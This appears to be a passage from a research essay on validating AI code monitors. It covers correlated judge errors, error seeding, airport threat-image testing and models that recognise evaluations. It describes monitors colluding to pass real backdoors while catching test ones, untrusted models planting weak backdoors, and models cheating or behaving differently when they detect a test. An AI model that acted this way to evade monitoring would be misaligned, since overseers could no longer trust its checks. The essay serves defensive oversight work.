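When a judge uses its own answers as the key, it marks another model's wrong answer as correct if both gave the same one. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 58 and wrong on 18. If they give the same wrong answer on 11 of those 18, the judge awards the weaker model 69 points (58 + 11) instead of 60.

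A model stronger than the judge is instead scored too low, because it loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose it answers 90 questions correctly, 78 of which the judge also gets right, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 5 others. It receives 83 points, and the true gap of 30 points between the two models shrinks to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leaderboard models as judges, and in some cases the judge inflated the scores of models from its own company even more.

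A code monitor can fail in the same way if it works out what a program should do and checks the program against that. If the monitor and the program's author misread the problem in the same way, the faulty program will pass the check. A monitor that looks for odd conditions in the code is less prone to this error.

### Forecasts and automated judges in 2026

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcome was already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but leaving out 154 suspect questions raised the mean slightly, to 0.78. Spiro contrasts these correlations with 0.1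 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research.

The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how much they share. Both errors are measured against the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the correlation reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

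*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that two kinds of automated judge shared many errors despite their different designs. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, while ordinary language models reason and then write a verdict. The researchers took 84 of the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev and had three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judge the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0 per cent repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

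An "error" in that study is a disagreement with human raters. The raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several raters, so some of the shared errors may be defensible. The Decider's training code used a model closely related to the OpenAI judge to label some of its examples, which shows how models from separate companies can acquire the same tendencies.

The result applies to a common way of saving money, in which a cheap judge handles every case and sends only the ones it is unsure about to a better judge. With the three original language models as the second judge, this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. If two monitors were arranged this way, the second would never check a backdoor that the first had confidently approved, and it might well have approved it too.

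Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges. With a correlation of 0.21, two monitors that each miss 20 per cent of flaws would both miss the same flaw about 7 per cent of the time.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

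Long before language models, software engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. In tests on a million random inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

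Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of the 48 programs that passed the initial screening, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among programs that failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs written by the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs written by different systems.

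Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the gains from voting across twelve models and 224 contest-style problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs gave 44 per cent of the improvement that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs in a group.

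### A monitor from another developer

One remedy is to use another developer's model as the monitor. This avoids most self-preference and makes collusion less likely, because the two models were trained separately. It should also reduce the number of shared blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tests this most directly, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the work found 56 of them, and a second review by the same model added only 8. When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it added 29.

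The two models' misses still overlapped. GPT-5.4 missed 57 per cent of all the errors but 69 per cent of those the first review missed. If the misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have found about 96 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a good one. These counts come from the best of three runs by the original model, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors without a human check.

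Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied many more pairs of models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The gain was largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar tendency on questions about medical images, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

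Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking helped so little partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. This would not apply to a backdoor, because the model that planted it would not be trying to remove it. A copy with fresh instructions might therefore help more than these results imply, if it can detect the backdoor and doesn't collude.

The main drawback of using an outside model as the monitor is that it may be less capable. A company whose own model is the strongest available will find no outside monitor of equal strength. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three checkers compared and could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse overall than the original model. On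 the code alone, the original model had the highest F1 score, 41 compared with 37 for GPT-5.4, though nobody tested whether that difference was more than chance.

A weaker outsider may be worth adding to a copy even if it would be a poor replacement for it. Suppose the copy misses 20 per cent of flaws and the outsider misses 35 per cent. If the outsider misses half of the flaws the copy misses, the two together miss 10 per cent, which is better than the 12 per cent for two copies in the opening example. If it misses 70 per cent of them, the pair misses 14 per cent, and a second copy would be the better choice.

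How a developer combines the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best member. For monitoring, it makes more sense to inspect a program if either monitor flags it, because one correct warning is then enough. This also produces more false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 0.9 per cent of 10,000 programs could raise about 180 false alarms, well over a budget of 100 inspections, unless they often flag the same good programs.

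None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same deliberate backdoor. Multiple-choice questions and forecasts are especially indirect evidence. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because they learned the same false fact or found the same option tempting, whereas a monitor misses a backdoor because it fails to notice something in the code or does not think it suspicious. The programming experiments are closer in subject, but they concern errors in writing code, and the planted errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?* were not designed by a saboteur to avoid notice. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that two monitors fail independently, but it doesn't show how strongly the failures of a particular pair are correlated. To measure that, a developer has to give both monitors the same hidden flaws and count how many of the first one's misses the second one catches.

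## Testing a checker beforehand with planted cases

A developer can estimate how often a monitor misses hidden flaws by planting some and counting how many it misses. Software engineers have planted errors in programs since about 1970, and airports routinely insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of baggage. In both fields, how much the result proves depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones.

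### Counting errors by planting some

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea of error seeding to H. D. Mills of IBM. Mills borrowed it from biologists, who estimate a fish population by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of a later catch carries the mark. In the software version, a tester adds S errors to a program, and someone who does not know which errors they are then debugs it. If this person finds s of the planted errors and n natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is

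n × S / s.

Suppose the tester plants 50 errors and the debugger finds 40 of them, or 80 per cent, along with 20 natural errors. If those 20 are also 80 per cent of the natural errors, the program had 25 natural errors and 5 are left.

But natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If they are half as likely to be found, the debugger has found only 40 per cent of them, so the program had 50 and 30 are left. The counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which estimate is right.

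| Chance of finding a natural error, compared with a planted one | Share of natural errors found | Natural errors in all | Natural errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 25 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 60% | 33 | 13 |
| Half | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| One quarter | 20% | 100 | 80 |

The formula assumes that natural and planted flaws are equally easy to find. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 natural ones. The formula would imply that only three natural flaws remained, which is hard to believe when the projects could run to millions of lines of code.

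Chance can also change the estimate a lot when the counts are small. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a program has 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, and the debugger finds 25 errors altogether. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct total of 80 natural errors. If 6 are planted, it gives 63, and if 4 are planted, it gives 105.

Later estimators explicitly include the difference in difficulty between natural and planted errors. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) use the ratio between the rate at which testing exposes a natural error and the rate at which it exposes a planted one. They simulated programs with 400 natural errors and stopped each test once it had exposed half of the planted errors. When the true ratio was one half but the estimator used a ratio of one, the average estimate was 238 natural errors, and only 2 per cent of the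 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true number.

When testing continued until it had exposed 90 per cent of the planted errors, the average estimate rose to 304, because longer testing gives the harder errors more chances to appear. A monitor that reads each program only once does not have this advantage.

Yip and colleagues also tried to estimate the ratio from the same test data. When half of the planted errors had been found, the calculation produced no estimate in about 44 per cent of the simulations. They advise testers to get the ratio from outside evidence, or to make the planted errors as similar to real ones as possible. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* suggests instead sorting errors into classes by difficulty, which works only if people can tell which class each error belongs to.

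In *Estimating the Number of Faults*, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) found that planting even a few errors makes the estimate of the number of faults much more precise when testing has been light. Once testing has removed about 70 per cent of the errors, planting has almost no benefit, because the effort of finding the planted errors cancels the gain in precision.

A related method needs no planted errors. Two people debug the same program separately, and the errors that both of them find serve as the marked fish. If one finds t errors, the other finds s, and c errors are on both lists, the estimated total is t × s / c. A developer with two monitors could do the same, but the estimate would be too low if the monitors tended to miss the same flaws. Suppose a set of programs has 100 flaws and each monitor catches 80. If their misses are independent, 64 flaws are on both lists and the estimate is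 100, which is correct. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 72 flaws are on both lists and the estimate is 89. Together the monitors have caught 88, so the developer would conclude that one flaw was left when there were 12.

Estimating the total number of real backdoors is less useful, because there may be none. If a monitor has caught no real backdoors, Mills's formula gives a total of zero, however many it has missed. Developers therefore use planted backdoors to estimate the monitor's catch rate instead, but this also assumes that real backdoors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to catch, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of planted backdoors will catch 40 per cent of real ones.

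### Fictional threats at the airport

Airport security has the most experience with testing checkers with planted cases during normal work. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a system that inserts artificial threats into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. Screeners get a message when they find an artificial threat, and also when they miss one by not responding in time.

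*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that threat image projection systems typically add a fictional threat to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. This gives screeners practice, since real bombs and guns are extremely rare, and measures their performance. The usual measure is the hit rate, or catch rate, which is the share of projected threats that a screener reports. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on it.

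One screener's hit rate can be misleading because some images are much harder than others, and a screener may get an unusually hard or easy set. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining enough data for statistical analysis and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find.

Buser and colleagues estimated how much data is enough, using about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They calculated the reliability of the hit rates, which is the share of the variation in hit rates that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 means 30 per cent of the variation is random error. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual.

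| Reliability | Projected threats needed per screener, average of eight half-years |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

A screener saw 345 projected threats per half-year on average, but many saw far fewer. In the last half-year, 82 per cent saw too few for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. The number needed had also increased, because most screeners now had high hit rates and their scores differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled or simply more familiar with the images, and the data could not show which.

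Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on projected threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had odds of passing a covert test that were higher by nearly half. Screeners found 79 per cent of the covert items, less than their hit rate on projected threats. The projected threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overestimated how many real threats the screeners would find.

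The study has no false alarm rates because the airport's system recorded only total rejections, and screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. A screener could therefore have had a high hit rate partly because they stopped more bags.

### Images that look wrong

Some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one airport. After an adjustment to make the sample representative, 24 per cent of the images had visible artefacts, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The screeners also judged 26 per cent of the scenes unrealistic. A scene could be unrealistic even if the image looked genuine, for example if a gun lay on top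 of a small purse, where it would be easy to see. Some images had both problems, and 34 per cent had at least one. That share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent for threats in bags and other luggage.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether artefacts made the threats easier to detect. They had 83 other screeners search the same images. Each image had one version with the threat and one without, and no screener saw both. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts attention early, whereas a screener may notice an impossible overlap only after spotting the threat.

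An odd angle reduced the miss rate by an estimated 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this artefact, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model of existing images, because nobody changed the angle of a threat while keeping the rest of the image the same.

The choice of bag mattered more than the artefacts. The system often projected threats onto bags with simple contents, whereas a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. When the researchers left out the simple images, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. Similarly, a planted backdoor may contain nothing that looks artificial and still be too easy to find because the program around it is short and tidy. Removing telltale signs from the planted code would not by itself correct this.

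### Monitors that recognise a test

An airport screener who can tell that a bomb on the X-ray is a test image still has no reason to let a real bomb through, but a developer can't assume the same of an untrusted monitor. The monitor's results on planted cases indicate how it will perform in real use only if it treats planted and real cases alike.

Suppose a colluding monitor passes every backdoor it classifies as real but catches 95 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80 per cent of the planted cases as tests, it catches 76 per cent of them in the validation. If it classifies 10 per cent of the real cases as tests, it catches only 9.5 per cent of them in use. Even a colluding monitor would catch both kinds at the same rate if it could not distinguish them and they were equally difficult. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens the validation more directly than a bad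 motive alone.

A monitor that misses many simple planted backdoors is unsuitable, whatever the cause. Catching nearly all of them does not prove that a monitor is suitable, since it may have done so only by recognising the test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a safety test, which measured whether they respected warnings, and in similar real programming work. In their written reasoning, the models said they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

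All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Developers usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better when they know someone is testing them. What the models thought the test was measuring may explain the result. They respected the warnings in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, and six models is a small sample.

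A monitor could similarly mistake a test with planted backdoors for a test of false alarms. It might then flag too few programs, and the test would underestimate the monitor's catch rate.

Counting only explicit mentions of being tested can miss cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

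Anthropic also looks for awareness in a model's internal activity. Figures from its card for Mythos 5.2 appear in a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. They give the share of test conversations in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice:

| Model | Share of test conversations |
|---|---|
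| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticises the card for confusing wording and for saying little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot use the 43 per cent to correct the test results.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Opus 4.8. When its researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour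 increased modestly, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

A small experiment suggests that the effect can differ sharply between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a statement that the task was a test of behaviour. The statement reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

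*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

None of these rates comes from models that were checking code for backdoors. A monitor given only a short program may have less information to help it recognise a test than a model doing a long task. But a developer would have to measure how often that particular monitor recognises tests, because a low rate in another kind of test is not a substitute.

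### What a validation report should state

The report should first state where the planted backdoors came from, because people, an older model and the untrusted model will probably write different kinds. Backdoors written by the untrusted model match the style of the code that the monitor will check, but a disloyal model may deliberately write weak ones. The report should also state whether the monitor could have seen the cases in training. Finally, it should list which cases the developer discarded and why, since discarding easy cases lowers the catch rate and discarding difficult ones raises it.

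The sample size should be the number of distinct backdoors of each kind, not the number of runs. If a monitor reads each of 30 backdoors ten times and catches them every time, it has still been tested on only 30 cases, so by the 3/n rule its true miss rate could be about 10 per cent.

False alarms matter as much as catches, and the developer should measure both rates at the same threshold. In the 2025 baggage experiment, each image had a version with the threat and a version without it. A developer can likewise prepare each program with and without its backdoor. If the monitor flags both versions, it is probably reacting to something else in the program. The test should also include ordinary programs of the kind the monitor is meant to check.

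Evidence that planted cases are realistic should cover both how easy they are to recognise and how hard their backdoors are to find. Reviewers or other models can try to pick out the planted cases from a mix with ordinary work. It is encouraging if reviewers do no better than chance, but the monitor may notice differences that they miss. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how detectable a given test is to current models.

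Difficulty is harder to establish, because nobody has a representative collection of real backdoors that models inserted on their own initiative. Without one, a developer can't measure the ratio that Yip and colleagues use. The report can instead show how the result changes under several assumptions. For example, suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of planted backdoors and there are ten real ones. The expected number it misses is 2 if it catches real backdoors as often as planted ones, 6 if it catches them half as often, and 8 if it catches them a quarter as often.

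The report should also give the exact versions of the monitor and the model it checks, the instructions, the threshold and the date of the test. If anything but the date changes, the test should be repeated. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may be recognisable to the next. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that rapid development makes safeguards hard to evaluate under realistic conditions, and that continual testing is needed.

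Repeating the old test on a new model may not be enough, because the new model may have learned the planted cases in training. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10 per cent of its threat images every year, and the researchers recommend replacing the easy ones first when hit rates approach 90 per cent. A developer can also keep some backdoors unpublished and use them only for retesting. If a new monitor does much better on the old cases than on equally difficult new ones, the old cases no longer give a fair estimate of its catch rate.
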